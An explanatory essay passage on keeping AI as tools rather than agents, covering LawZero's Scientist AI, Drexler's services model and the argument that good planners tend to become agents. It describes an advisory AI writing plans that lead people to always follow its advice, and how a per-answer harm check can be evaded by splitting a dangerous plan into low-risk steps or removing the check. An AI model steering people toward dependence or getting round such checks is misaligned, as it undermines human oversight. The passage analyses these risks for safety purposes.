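Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is now researching such agents and has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. It is not yet known whether a predictor trained this way can match the models that produced the proofs of 2026.

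### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered another alternative in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to develop as a collection of services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. To develop a drug, for example, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and a third plan the tests. Other services would build better services, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system pursuing a long-term goal.

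Drexler's model is consistent with much of what Gwern says about learning. In it, a service can learn by reinforcement and even act without approval, as a driverless taxi does, as long as its job is limited. Gwern summarises Drexler's report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

Whether a collection of AI services can match a single agent depends largely on how long it takes to pass work between them. If ten services each take six minutes and a person spends an hour checking the result after each one, the job takes 11 hours, ten of them spent on checking. Software that passed the work along would remove nearly all of those ten hours, but the collection would then behave much like one agent. A company could instead keep people at the two or three handovers where a mistake would be expensive, and finish the job in three or four hours.

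### When someone carries out the plan

The essay *Tools want to become agents* argues that a sufficiently good planner won't stay a tool. Suppose people ask an advisory AI for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful. The best plan for almost any goal may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might only include steps that lead people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice.

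Commenters on the essay replied that a tool does the limited job it is given and then stops. Google Maps, for example, only gives directions to the place the user asked for. The essay's author answered that telling an AI to suggest a plan and stop limits what the AI does, but not what the plan contains. That is correct, but a person still has to carry out the plan, and can refuse if they recognise that it would give the AI more power. Another commenter objected that earlier generations of tools hadn't turned themselves into agents, and asked for a technical account of when tools would start to do so.

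A user could also turn a predictor into an agent by a simpler route that doesn't depend on the AI's plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have other software carry out each answer. If the software also fed the results back in, the combined system would be an agent. The predictor would be the same, but the arrangement would have changed from an advisory design to full delegation.

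The main proposed safeguard is to have Scientist AI check its own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The same check could block dangerous actions by other companies' agents.

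Limiting the risk of each answer may not make a long plan safe. Suppose the system withholds any answer with a 1% or greater chance of causing serious harm. If a plan has 100 steps, each with an independent 0.9% chance, every step would pass the check, but the whole plan would have about a 60% chance of causing serious harm. The system would have to assess the whole plan, which is difficult if the user reveals only one step at a time. A user who controls the software could also remove the check. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures can't solve this alone, and also call for laws and international treaties.
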